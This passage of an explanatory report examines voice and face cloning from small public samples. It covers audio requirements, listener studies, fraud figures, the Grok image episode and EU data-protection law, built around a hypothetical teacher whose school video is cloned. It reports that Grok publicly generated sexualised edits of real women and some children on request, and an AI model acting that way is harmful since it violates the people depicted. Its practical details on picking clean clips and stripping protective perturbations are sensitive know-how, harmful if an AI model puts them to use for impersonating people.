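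Smaller models gain more from fine-tuning. Alania-2 can be fine-tuned on one to five minutes of a person's speech, which takes about two minutes on one graphics processor. Across four speakers, fine-tuning raised similarity from 0.66 to 0.77. More speech did not always help. For one person, a clone trained on 580 seconds of speech scored 0.68, while one trained on 78 seconds scored 0.72. Its developers think that matching the recording session mattered more than the amount of audio. If they are right, part of the apparent gain in likeness comes from the clone reproducing the sound of the microphone and room.

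Fine-tuning a clone of a professional voice once took hours of studio recording, but now a little over a minute of audio can be enough, which is less than many voice messages. The distinction between zero-shot and fine-tuned cloning is therefore less of a safeguard than it might seem.

### Poor recordings

Someone cloning a stranger's voice usually can't choose how it was recorded. Jin and colleagues designed their benchmark to test cloning from poor recordings. They mixed reference clips with ten kinds of background noise, including kitchens, cars and cafeterias, at a tenth of the speech's power (10 decibels below it). About half of the 18 models made hardly any more word errors than with clean clips, and the rest did worse to varying degrees. Many models also lost some of the detail that makes a voice recognisable.

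Alania-2, one of the fragile systems, skipped 29% to 49% of the words when the noise was 12 decibels below the speech, slightly quieter than in the benchmark. Its makers therefore check uploads for noise, echo and distortion. Choosing the cleanest 20 seconds of a recording instead of the first 20 raised similarity from 0.637 to 0.672.

Other people's voices in a recording interfere with cloning more than noise from machines or traffic does. When Jin and colleagues mixed a second speaker into the reference, every model got worse at copying the voice, and the louder the second speaker was, the worse the copy. This is probably because the recording doesn't reliably indicate which voice to copy. A teacher's voice in a classroom video therefore has some accidental protection if the children talk over it.

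Cleaning up the reference clip can make a clone sound better but less like the speaker. Giraldo and colleagues cleaned their reference clips with Sidon, a tool that restores noisy speech. The clones sounded cleaner and made slightly fewer mistakes, but with F5-TTS their similarity to the speaker fell from 0.35 to 0.28. Sidon probably removes some of the speaker's vocal characteristics along with the noise. Mikheev and colleagues found that cleaning helps with noisy amateur recordings but can slightly reduce similarity on good ones, so they recommend leaving good recordings unprocessed.

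Accent may matter too, but the evidence is limited. In Jin and colleagues' tests, clones made from Indian-accented English had the most distorted sound on average, and clones made from Canadian-accented English were less distorted. The tests included only 40 speakers across 12 accents, and four of the accents had one speaker each. The researchers treat the result as a gap to investigate.

Language makes a clearer difference. In tests by Mikheev and colleagues, similarity fell by about 0.05 when the new sentence was in a different language from the reference clip. Alania-2, trained only on Turkish, scored 0.41 when it generated Turkish speech in an English speaker's voice, while a larger multilingual model that Alania-2's makers had trained further scored 0.64. Both figures are from before the last stage of Alania-2's training. A multilingual model therefore needs less from the clip than a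 model trained on one language.

The text the user types also affects the result. Jin and colleagues found that all the models made more word errors on long texts, and that most made mistakes with unusual formatting, such as web addresses and dates written in digits. Scripts from real scam calls caused only a small rise in errors, but an AI model rated the emotion in the cloned speech as less suited to those scripts. None of these limits would matter much for a short clip like the one the stranger posts of the teacher.

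Several research groups have also developed tools that people can use to protect their speech recordings before posting them. The tools add a faint disturbance meant to be inaudible to people but to confuse cloning models. Jin and colleagues found that the best of these, SafeSpeech and a variant called SPEC, reduced the similarity of clones on most models. Removing the disturbance with Demucs, a standard cleaning tool, recovered only a little of the lost similarity. Giraldo and colleagues found Sidon far better than Demucs at restoring noisy speech, so a stranger using Sidon might recover more. The disturbance has to be added before a recording goes online, so it can't protect videos that are already there.

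### What companies ask for

Companies generally ask for more audio than their models need. NVIDIA's *How do I build a voice cloning system* specifies a clean clip of 5 to 30 seconds for zero-shot cloning. For a permanent custom voice, such as a brand's, it calls for 30 minutes to several hours of high-quality recordings. Alania-2 accepts clips of 3 to 30 seconds and recommends 20 to 30. If a customer uploads a longer recording, the software picks out the cleanest 20 seconds.

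A stated minimum like this is advice on how to get a good result, and cloning can work with less. NVIDIA asks for five seconds, but the open models in Turetzky and Adi's test worked with three, with similarity about 0.05 lower than at five. NVIDIA's half-hour is far more than the 78 seconds that gave Alania-2 a good fine-tuned clone, though a company that wants one polished voice for all its customer calls has reason to ask for more.

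The popular figure of three seconds is about right for the minimum audio that cloning software will accept, but longer clips can give a better copy. In the YouTube test, clones made from three seconds of audio scored 0.09 to 0.13 lower than those made from ten seconds.

### One photograph or several

Extra photographs don't always help as much as extra seconds of speech, because a second picture from the same angle would mostly repeat the first. The embedding methods need only one picture. Methods that train on the person, such as DreamBooth, commonly use three to five, and the extra ones help most when they show the person from other angles or in different light.

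The difference hardly matters for anyone who appears in a video. At 25 frames a second, the teacher's 40-second video contains 1,000 pictures of the scene. Many are nearly identical, but if she turns her head once, the stranger has a side view as well as a frontal one. He took a single frame because the service needed only one.

The picture can be small. ArcFace, a face-recognition network, works on a crop of 112 by 112 pixels. In a high-definition video, a standing woman who nearly fills the height of the frame has a head about 120 pixels tall, which is roughly enough for ArcFace to compute a face embedding. An animated portrait needs a sharper picture because viewers will see the image itself.

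Identity scores for faces need the same caution as scores for voices. To measure how much a second or third photograph helps, a test has to use one network throughout and compare the results with a picture of the person that the generator was not given.

### The teacher's ten seconds

"Enough" is fairly well defined when software scores a clone, because the software has a threshold above which it treats two recordings as the same person. With three seconds of clean speech, clones pass that threshold on average, and with ten seconds they pass it comfortably.

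Many people who appear in online videos have posted far more than that. Alania-2 started with 38,494 Turkish recordings from YouTube. After music, other languages, poor sound and unreliable transcripts were removed, 1,772 hours of speech remained, which software sorted into 19,969 voices, an average of about five minutes each. The amount per voice varies widely, a few prolific speakers raise the average, and people who appear on YouTube are not typical of everyone. But someone with a thirtieth of the average would still have about ten seconds of usable speech.

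The teacher has 40 seconds at most. If her video were as clean as those in Turetzky and Adi's test, a clone from a random ten seconds would score between 0.62 and 0.66, but hers is probably worse. They used only videos of at least three minutes with full-quality sound and one dominant speaker, so a short school video would not have qualified. Echo from the hall and children talking over her would lower the score. But the stranger can listen to the whole video and choose ten seconds in which she speaks alone. He could also try several clips and keep the one that gives the closest copy.

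Posting a shorter video would not have protected her much, since a clone made from three clean seconds would still have scored above 0.5 for similarity on average. The stranger could get her usual rhythm and intonation from ten minutes of audio, but not from 40 seconds. Software that scores similarity largely ignores these, but the parents and colleagues who hear her every week might notice the difference.

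## Do the copies fool people, and what harm has followed?

Cloned voices fool many people who don't know the speaker. In five recent listening tests, people took clones for real human speech between 29% and 70% of the time. Friends and relatives may be harder to fool, but few researchers have tested them. The harm is harder to measure. The FBI's figures for AI-related fraud combine cloned voices with fake profiles, documents and videos. Most well-documented voice cases involve public figures with hours of recordings online.

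### Does the clone sound like the same person?

Researchers separately ask listeners whether two recordings come from the same person and whether a recording is real, because a clone can sound human without sounding like the person it copies.

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested whether listeners mistake a cloned voice for the real speaker's. The researchers used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone the voices of 220 American volunteers from two recordings each. They then played pairs of clips, mostly single sentences, to 304 listeners who didn't know that some of the voices were clones. The median listener judged a clone and its real speaker to be the same person 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 100% for two real recordings of one person and 11% for two different people with similar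 voices.

A newer experiment comes closer to the teacher's case. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) cloned the voices of 100 American public figures, making each clone from one clip, typically about 12 seconds long, of a YouTube interview or podcast. Their 1,290 listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person 59% of the time. They said the same of two real recordings of one person from different occasions only 69% of the time, and of recordings of two different people with similar backgrounds 26% of the time. So people are fairly bad at matching unfamiliar voices even when both are genuine, and cloning lowers the rate by only another ten points. When both real clips came from a single recording, the rate rose to 91%. Recording conditions probably explain much of the gap between the two studies, since Barrington's team collected each volunteer's clips through one web page,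 while Tang and Groh's speakers moved between studios.

Tang and Groh also compared their listeners with eleven speech models, including six built to recognise speakers. Listeners accepted high-scoring clones less often than real recordings with the same similarity score. Software thresholds, which three-second clones pass on average, therefore somewhat overstate how well a clone persuades people.

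### Does the clone sound real?

Barrington's team played single clips to another 300 people and asked whether each was real or AI-generated. They did only slightly better than chance, and a fifth of them scored at or below chance on the clones.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found no reliable difference in how often listeners judged clones and real voices to be human. They made the clones with ElevenLabs, using about four minutes of reading from each of 40 speakers. They cut background noise and breaths from every clip, including the real ones, which removes some of the clues listeners rely on. Generic AI voices did much worse, with listeners calling them human only about 40% of the time.

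Two smaller studies used well-known voices. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, cloned the voices of four British and American newsreaders with TorToise, an open-source system, after fine-tuning it on at least an hour of each person's speech. López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, cloned celebrities' voices from interviews. If a group of listeners could not tell clones from people, the last two columns of the table would show the same figure for that group.

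| Test | Listeners | Speech used for each clone | Clip heard | Clones called real | Real voices called real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | two recordings | about 5 seconds | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and people only | 50 | about 4 minutes | one sentence | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, with generic AI voices added | 50 | about 4 minutes | one sentence | 70% | 72% |
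| Gohsen and colleagues | 30 | at least an hour | 11–15 seconds | 37% | 70% |
| López-Jareño and colleagues, Spanish interviews | 28 | 1–2 minutes | about 10 seconds | 29% | 78% |

Across these tests, clones made from more source audio were not more convincing. The newsreaders' clones were made from by far the most audio, but listeners detected them more often than the clones that Lavan's team made from four minutes. The cloning system, the editing and the kind of speech probably matter more. Clones are easier to detect in spontaneous speech. The Spanish listeners detected 71% of cloned interviews but only 51% of cloned audiobooks.

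Listeners have also become more suspicious. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) repeated a 2021 online game in which volunteers hear a clip and call it real or fake, and collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people on 138 speech systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% in 2021, but correctly accepted only 64.1% of the real clips, down from 72.7%. The new game used different real recordings, which may explain part of the drop. Players caught 76.8% of the fakes from flow-matching systems such as F5-TTS, but only 61.3% of those from commercial services.

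### People who know the voice

The parents and colleagues who would see the teacher's clip know how she talks, and very little research covers people like them. López-Jareño and colleagues found that listeners who knew a celebrity's voice judged its clips correctly 76.7% of the time, against 73.9% for listeners who didn't, not a significant difference. They also cite an earlier survey of 200 people in which accuracy rose from about 50% for unfamiliar voices to about 80% for familiar ones. By contrast, Gohsen and colleagues describe a study in which people who knew a university professor recognised his clone as fake only 37% of the time.

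*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* tests how people hear a friend's cloned voice more closely than a study of television celebrities can, because the researchers recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. The 47 listeners who knew the voices found the clones less trustworthy than real recordings, or at best equally trustworthy, while 47 strangers tended to rate the clones higher. The researchers suggest that cloning software smooths accents and styles towards an average that strangers like. Friends may hear the smoothing as a loss, but they could find a voice slightly off without realising that it is fake.

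*I cloned my voice with AI and my mother couldn't tell*, published by Understanding AI, describes a journalist's informal test of a clone of his own voice. People who didn't know him well could tell his real voice from the clone 54% of the time. One of them mistook his real voice for the AI and described it as a "mopey person with a cold". An old friend from graduate school was wrong on 11 of 12 clips.

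### Faces and video

Barrington and colleagues review studies in which participants did no better than guessing when asked to tell real head shots from AI-generated ones. Lavan and colleagues cite several in which people judged generated faces human more often than real ones. Much of this work used faces of people who don't exist, so it doesn't show that a generated picture of the teacher would pass for her.

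Results for video vary more. In some of the studies that Barrington's team reviewed, people did only slightly better than chance on videos of someone talking, while a large study of faked political speeches found accuracy of 80% or more. Audiences have more to go on when the fake shows a famous politician, because they know both the person and their opinions. Müller and Choong cite a pooled analysis of 56 studies with 86,155 participants, in which accuracy was 55.5% across all kinds of fakes and highest for audio, at 62%.

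### What a laboratory leaves out

Participants in most of these tests sit somewhere quiet, know that some clips are fake, and have nothing at stake. Someone answering the phone isn't looking for a fake. An old-fashioned phone line also cuts out sound above about 3,400 hertz, which removes some of the flaws a listener could otherwise hear in a clone.

It is difficult to reproduce the urgency of a real scam call in a study. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) had 22 people judge whether recordings of scam scripts, half of them read by humans, were AI-generated. They were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than chance, but the AI voices were generic and only two human speakers took part, so one unusual reader could have lowered the score. Gohsen's team had all their listeners judge half of the newsreaders' audio clips while watching for a sequence of digits,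 and accuracy barely changed (66% against 68% without the digits). That task is much less distressing than hearing your daughter cry on the phone.

The closest test to a real call is *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025). For each of seven pairs of relatives or friends, the researchers cloned one person's voice and placed a scam call to the other, with the caller ID showing the number the victim trusted. They found the combination highly persuasive. The study was too small, at 14 participants, to give a success rate, and it can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the number. The only immediate defence participants could think of was a family codeword, which a scammer wouldn't know even with a perfect clone. The victim of a live call can also ask the caller a question, which a listener in a laboratory test can't do.

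### Fraud by impersonation

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report for 2025. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* lists 22,364 such complaints and losses of nearly $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. AARP, the American association for older people, puts older adults' share at $352 million.

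Little of this money can be clearly linked to voice cloning. Investment scams accounted for $632 million, according to the trade publication PPC Land, and they can use AI for a profile picture, a chat script or a celebrity video. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, accounted for $30 million. The criminal may support the email with a call in a cloned voice, but the figure also includes cases that involved only AI-written emails. Romance scams accounted for $19 million.

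The FBI said the figures may be too low, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* infers from AI's small share of investment losses that most victims can't recognise the technology. The small share could equally mean that most investment fraud doesn't need AI. The figures could also be too high, because victims may wrongly blame AI. Players in Müller and Choong's game called more than a third of real recordings fake, so a frightened parent's belief that the voice on the phone was a clone, and not a stranger sobbing, is weak evidence that it was.

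Other official totals are even less useful for measuring harm from cloning, because they sort losses by type of scam and not by whether cloning was used. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists $797.9 million in losses to government impersonation in 2025, by any method from a letter to a phone call. The largest category listed by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, is investment scams, at $7.9 billion.

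These totals don't show where the criminals got the voices. Laboratory results show that a few seconds of audio from a public video would be enough to copy a voice, and families who receive such calls often suspect social media. But a criminal could also have recorded an earlier call. In the $25.6 million theft that the Copyright Office describes, the people copied worked for a multinational firm, where recordings of senior staff are easy to find. Short public samples are a plausible source for this kind of fraud, but nobody has shown how often criminals use them.

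### Sexual images and the Grok episode

Sexual imagery is the clearest case of harm from very little public data. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X began replying to photographs of women and asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to redraw the women in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly, often under the woman's own post. Some of the pictures showed children. xAI first limited the feature to paying subscribers and then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Regulators in several countries opened investigations.

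The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Outsiders could sample the images because Grok posted them in public, so this estimate is better than any available for cloned voices. It doesn't measure the number of victims, because an image alone doesn't show whether the person is real or consented, and one woman may appear in many images. Outsiders can't sample images edited in the same way on a private computer with an open-weight model.

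The source is clear, though, when the request for the edit appears under the photograph. One ordinary public picture was enough to make the edit. Hardly anyone was deceived, since everyone could read the request.

### Words the person never said

The best-known false statement in a cloned voice is a January 2024 call to Democratic voters in New Hampshire, in which President Biden appeared to tell them not to vote in the primary. Barrington and colleagues report that a political consultant paid a magician $150 to make the audio with ElevenLabs, whose instant cloning cost as little as $5 a month. The call reached an estimated tens of thousands of people, and the consultant was later fined $6 million. Nobody knows how many voters stayed home because of it.

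Gohsen and colleagues describe two cases. In 2023 somebody cloned the voices of newsreaders from the German programme *Tagesschau* to spread falsehoods about the war in Ukraine and the Covid-19 pandemic. In early 2025 far-right channels used a clone of the journalist Georgina Findlay's voice. Such clips don't need a fake face, because the cloned narration can run over ordinary stock footage.

All these people have hours of clean speech online, so their cases are weak evidence of what someone could do with ten seconds from a school video. A closer case is that of the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore. In January 2024 a recording spread in which he seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The school district put him on leave, and he received threats. Police concluded that the school's athletic director had made the recording with AI. The principal was not famous, and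 the clip harmed him before anyone established that it was fake. But a colleague could have recorded him at a staff meeting, so the voice sample may not have come from public video.

There is no reliable count of false statements like these, only cases that reached the press, and cases involving famous people reach it more easily. The suspicion that Müller and Choong measured also creates a related harm, because someone recorded saying something terrible can now call the recording a clone, and some listeners will believe it.

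### Lost work for performers

Performers have reason to fear competition from copies of themselves, but the evidence of lost income is weaker than for the other harms discussed here. Like most established voice actors, the French actress Françoise Cadol, whose cloned voice appeared in a *Tomb Raider* compilation, had a catalogue of professional recordings that a cloner could use. Cloning from short public samples mainly threatens performers who have recorded little.

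An employer can avoid paying an actor without cloning one, by using a generic library voice to read an audiobook or advertisement. Listeners find these voices less human than clones, but they are often good enough. A fall in a narrator's bookings could come from generic voices, clones of other people or a weak market. Performers' lawsuits identify particular copies, but they don't provide an estimate of the total work lost.

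Research on performers has focused more on how cloning affects their sense of self. *When voices can be cloned*, a study of singers, proposes that cloning can threaten a singer's vocal identity. It cites brain studies in which people process their own voice differently from other voices, but acknowledges that they don't show that cloning causes the threat.

### When nobody is deceived

The harm to the women in the Grok episode did not depend on anyone being deceived. Everyone could see that the pictures were edits, and a label saying so would not have helped. A cloned voice can do the same kind of harm. If the stranger clones the teacher's voice reading an obscene story and posts it with the title "AI voice test", no parent will think she said it, but her pupils will still have heard it in her voice.

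One explanation is that privacy includes control over how a person appears to others, as well as over secrets. The teacher's voice and face normally go with her decisions, so using them without her consent takes that control from her. The loss also lasts, because a stranger who keeps her speaker embedding can generate new speech in her voice at any time, and she can't change her voice as she would a password. On this view, cloning harms her even if nobody ever hears the result.

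Critics can reply that a clone kept on the stranger's computer reveals nothing about the teacher that he hadn't already learned from the video, that nobody thinks worse of her because of it, and that she may never find out. People have always done impressions of their teachers in private and imagined them saying absurd things. Treating a private clone as an injury would mean policing what people do alone with a computer, which the Copyright Office's proposal avoids by attaching liability to distribution, not creation.

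The reply is persuasive for a harmless voice clone that nobody else hears. It is much weaker once the stranger publishes the clip, because publication hurts her whether or not the audience is fooled. It is also weaker for sexual images, because many people would feel wronged to discover such a picture even if only one man had ever seen it. A private file can also leak, a risk the teacher never agreed to, though a risk of injury is usually less serious than the injury itself.

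In her case the stranger does post the clip, and some of the parents believe it. A correction from the school might change their minds within days, but it would not remove the clip or give her any say over the next one.

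## Does European data-protection law cover a voice or face that is already public?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers voices and faces that are already public, because it has no general exception for information that anyone can find online. If the teacher lives and works in Milan, it protects her voice and face in the school video much as it would in a private file. The stranger, the company that runs the cloning service and the platform that carries the clip may all have duties to her under the GDPR. Her rights are broad, but enforcing them can take more than a year, and they are hard to use against someone she can't name.

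The GDPR governs the processing of personal data, which includes collecting, storing, altering and publishing it. Personal data means any information about an identified or identifiable person. This includes voices and images, according to *Avvertimento nei confronti degli utilizzatori dei servizi di generazione di contenuti multimediali* (2026), a warning from Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante).

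A controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data, needs one of six legal bases. The two that could matter here are the person's consent and "legitimate interests", which can allow processing without consent unless the person's interests outweigh the controller's. The controller must also be able to prove that it complied, so anyone relying on the teacher's consent to the clone would have to show that she gave it.

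### Training on scraped recordings

A developer may have collected the teacher's video, among millions of others, to train the model. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, covers this stage in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), dated 7 July. The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October. According to the law firm Reed Smith's briefing *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026), the final version will not appear before the end of 2026.

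If the developer pays another company to scrape recordings on its instructions, the developer is normally the controller. If the developer uses a collection that someone else has already scraped, the scraper is responsible for the scraping and the developer for the training. Two organisations that plan the collection and the model together are jointly responsible.

Consent is an unlikely legal basis because the developer has no contact with most of the people whose data it collects. The EDPB also rejects the argument that posting something publicly counts as consent to scraping. The absence of a robots.txt file, which site owners use to ask automated collectors to keep out, isn't consent either.

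The remaining legal basis, legitimate interests, has three conditions. The developer must have a lawful, specific and real interest, such as building a product. The processing must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would work equally well. The interests and rights of the people recorded must not override the developer's interest. This last condition, known as the balancing test, takes account of how sensitive the data are, how the processing could affect people and what they could reasonably expect. The EDPB counts deepfakes among the possible effects, so a developer has to consider what its users might later do with the model.

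People's expectations depend heavily on where the recording was posted. In the EDPB's examples, people can reasonably expect developers to use what they upload to an open platform that warns users about scraping, but not what they upload to a platform that blocks scrapers and forbids AI training. The teacher's position is less clear. People are more likely to expect reuse of things they made public themselves, but the school may have posted the video, and she may never have read the platform's terms. The video may also show children. *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) lists six steps that the EDPB wants developers to take before collecting anything, including skipping sites used mainly by minors.

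In one example in the draft, an organisation collects many public voice recordings to build and sell a voice-generation tool, and does nothing further to protect the data or limit malicious reuse. The EDPB concludes that it cannot rely on legitimate interests. This is an easy case because the organisation took no precautions, and the draft does not state which precautions would be enough for a voice tool. In a parallel example about a text generator, the developer can rely on legitimate interests because it uses only material that people clearly made public, restricts harmful outputs, limits memorisation and helps people exercise their rights. A hosted voice service could take similar steps, but a developer that releases an open-weight model would find this much harder because it can't restrict what users do after they download it.

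The teacher would probably not be told about the training. A controller that obtains people's data from someone else normally has to inform them, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The EDPB accepts this exception for a huge collection of posts going back 20 years with no direct identifiers, but not for a group of 5,000 people whose names and email addresses the developer has. For most voice collections, the teacher could at best look for her school's channel in a list of sources on the developer's website.

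Commentators disagree on whether the draft asks too much or too little. Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) credits the EDPB with admitting that developers may not know what they have collected and cannot easily make a model unlearn it, but objects that some of the draft's requirements don't reflect those limits. The American privacy group EPIC urged the EDPB to go further.

Britain has kept its own version of the GDPR, and its Information Commission set out expectations for AI developers on 8 October 2026. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, finds the British and EU positions broadly aligned, though they differ on documentation and on especially sensitive data.

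### Uploading the clip

A model can clone the teacher without having trained on her video, so the upload matters more to her than the training. The stranger decides whose voice to copy and why, which would ordinarily make him a controller. But the GDPR does not apply to an individual's purely personal or household activity. If he clones her with an open-weight model on his own computer and shows nobody, this exemption probably covers him. The GDPR regulates what people do with data but doesn't give her ownership of her voice or face. Denmark has proposed a specific right in one's likeness.

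The exemption covers only the individual, so a company that provides him with the tools must still comply. A company hosting the tools might argue that it is merely a processor, which handles data on a customer's instructions. That is plausible if the company runs the request and immediately deletes everything. It is less plausible if the company decides how long to keep the voice, as Google does with its one-year limit, or uses the clip to improve its model. The company would then be a controller too, possibly jointly with the individual.

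The host of the cloning service would struggle to find a legal basis under the GDPR for copying the teacher's voice. She hasn't consented, and the stranger can't consent for her by ticking a box. The GDPR also allows processing that is necessary for a contract with the person whose data it is, but the stranger's subscription isn't a contract with her. The host could claim a legitimate interest in selling its service, which would have to be weighed against her interests and rights. But she would hardly expect a company to copy her voice from a school video at a stranger's request, and a clone can damage her badly. A host with no way of checking that she agreed would probably fail this balancing test.

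### Is a speaker embedding biometric data?

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing "special categories" of data, including data about health, political opinions and sex life, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Biometric data fall under this prohibition only when a controller processes them "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone. Article 4(14) defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm their unique identification. A voice or face embedding could therefore meet the definition because it can identify the person, but fall outside the prohibition because the controller isn't using it for that purpose.

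One argument for strict protection is that many embeddings come from networks built to recognise speakers or faces. These embeddings can be matched against other recordings or photographs of the teacher, whatever the host intended when it computed them. The host's purpose is also arguably to identify her, since a clone is only useful if people take it for one particular person. The Garante gave this view some support in October 2025, when it referred to biometric data of the people pictured in its order against the "undressing" service Clothoff, discussed below.

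The opposing argument is that Article 9 refers to the controller's purpose, and a cloning service aims to produce speech, not to establish who somebody is. Listeners recognise a cloned voice by ear, as they would recognise an impressionist's imitation. The Garante made purpose part of the test in its December 2025 warning, writing that a voice or image counts as biometric only if someone processes it technically to identify a person uniquely. Protection based on the speaker embedding would also depend on how the system is built. VALL-E and F5-TTS continue or fill in a recording without computing a separate speaker embedding, yet the teacher suffers the same harm.

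The second reading fits the wording of Article 9 better, so a service that only generates speech probably doesn't process special-category data merely by making an embedding. The Clothoff order is weak evidence against this, because naked images can reveal other sensitive information and the finding did not depend on the biometric label.

Article 9 applies more clearly to a service that uses embeddings to check consent, as Alania-2 does before fine-tuning, because confirming that two recordings come from the same person is identification under any interpretation. An honest customer can explicitly consent to this check. But if the stranger submitted the teacher's clip, the service would have to process her biometric data without her consent to discover that the voice wasn't his, and none of the exceptions obviously fits. Perversely, a host that skips the check avoids this problem.

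If Article 9 did apply, the host might rely on the exception for data that the person has "manifestly made public". In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that the person must have clearly and deliberately chosen to make the data available to everyone. Appearing in a video that the school posted may not be enough. Even if it were, the teacher would have made public only her voice, not measurements of it. Similarly, the EDPB advised police forces in earlier guidance that publishing a photograph does not make public the biometric data that software can extract from it. The exception also lifts only the ban in Article 9, so the host would still need an ordinary legal basis.

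Whether embeddings are special-category data matters more to developers than to the teacher, since the host probably lacks a legal basis either way. If they are, a developer can't rely on legitimate interests alone to compute one for every speaker in a scraped collection. The EDPB would tolerate sensitive data that enters a training set by accident, provided that the developer filters it out, deletes what it finds and keeps it out of the model's outputs. That tolerance doesn't cover sensitive data processed on purpose. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* (2026) explains that the EU's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, would create an explicit legal basis for the accidental sensitive data that remains after filtering.

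A stored clone is usually personal data, whether or not it is biometric. In a December 2024 opinion, summarised in ODO 24's *Processing of personal data in the context of artificial intelligence models*, the EDPB gave the example of a model fine-tuned on one person's recordings to mimic their voice, which inherently contains information about that person. An embedding with no name attached is harder to classify. The Maltese regulator, the IDPC, notes in its summary of the EDPB's July 2026 texts that the same data may be anonymous for one entity but not for another. The host holds the teacher's clip alongside the embedding, so it would have difficulty claiming that the embedding is anonymous.

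### Generating the fake

A clip of the teacher saying something she never said is personal data about her even though it is false. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and the EDPB applies this requirement to a model's outputs when its developer expects the model to produce personal data. A convincing fake presented as genuine is deliberately inaccurate, so it fails that requirement.

The Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, has acted against Clothoff, a service that let users upload a photograph of a clothed person and receive a fake nude, with options to change the pose or swap the face. It opened an investigation in August 2025 and issued an urgent order on 1 October against the operator, AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., a company in the British Virgin Islands. Liguori and Ciapparelli (2025), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff*, describe three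 violations: the company did not stop minors from using the service or users from uploading pictures of children, it lacked proper safeguards for the data of the people pictured, and its "Fake" watermark was barely visible and easy to remove. datenschutz notizen's *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders an immediate stop to deepfake app* adds that the service had no system for checking consent.

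In its order, the Garante held Clothoff's operator responsible for failing to protect the people in the photographs, even though users had chosen the images. A voice-cloning host with no consent check would be open to much the same criticism, though its service has legitimate uses and Clothoff's had hardly any.

Liguori and Ciapparelli describe the order as restricting the processing of data for Italian users, so it may not stop a user in another country from uploading a photograph of a woman in Milan. Whether a company in the British Virgin Islands would comply is a separate question.

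The Garante found many services on the market that generate audio and video from the voices or images of third parties, famous or not. On 18 December 2025 it warned users of these services that using them without a legal basis, and without first informing the people copied, would probably violate the GDPR. The warning listed Article 9 as well as the ordinary rules on fairness and legal basis. The Garante also reminded providers to build data protection into their services from the start.

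The warning closely fits the stranger's case, but it is not a finding that anyone broke the law. Regulators issue such warnings about processing that is likely to break the law, so their main value is in making it harder for anyone to plead ignorance afterwards. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Relazione sull’attività 2025* names Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff as examples of the platforms whose users the warning was meant for.

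### Publishing it: the Mentana case

Once the stranger posts the clip publicly, he loses the household exemption. The Court of Justice settled this in 2003, when it held that a Swedish church volunteer who put information about her colleagues on a website was not acting in a purely private capacity. He needs a legal basis for publishing the clip, and he has no consent. He might defend it as satire, since the GDPR requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression.

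The Garante considered that defence in a case brought by Enrico Mentana, who directs the evening news on the Italian channel La7. The satirical programme *Striscia la Notizia* had used AI to dub real studio footage of him with lines by its own writers. The clips went out on television, the programme's website and social media. Mentana complained that many people had believed them, and cited comments calling him stupid, ignorant and drunk.

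PPC Land (2026) sets out the defences of the broadcaster, R.T.I. It had paid for the footage under a 2021 licence from La7, which had received regular reports of how the programme used it and had not objected. R.T.I. argued that the clips were satire, and that software had simply replaced a human impersonator. It said it had disclosed the use of AI from the first broadcast, with notes under the videos on its site and a scrolling caption on its streaming service. It also argued that a man as prominent as Mentana should expect satire.

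Mentana replied that La7 could license its footage but could not authorise others to alter it to the detriment of the people in it. He also argued that the clips differed from an impression, because an impersonator imitates a person's characteristic traits but doesn't alter recordings of the person.

In decision 577 of 23 July 2026, the Garante accepted that the clips were a form of free expression, and that Italian law allows satire to use personal data without consent if it respects the person's rights and dignity. But the footage was real, the invented remarks concerned real news and sounded plausible, and the clips lacked the exaggeration that would have made the falsehood obvious. The disclaimers were not clear enough for an average or inattentive viewer, or for someone who tuned in halfway through. The Garante found that R.T.I. had breached the principles of lawfulness, fairness and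 transparency in Article 5 and the duty in Article 25 to design data protection into the processing.

It formally reprimanded R.T.I. and banned it from using Mentana's data in this way again, except to keep the material for possible court proceedings. It imposed no fine, because the technology was recent and the legal question new, especially for entertainment. Breaking the ban could bring a fine and criminal penalties. R.T.I. had thirty days from notification to appeal, and no appeal had been publicly reported by early December 2026.

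R.T.I. said it had dubbed Mentana with a voice that was not his, but Il Sole 24 Ore's *Data Protection Authority* reports that the programme had manipulated both his image and his voice. This discrepancy doesn't seem to have affected the outcome, which depended on viewers being able to believe he had said the words.

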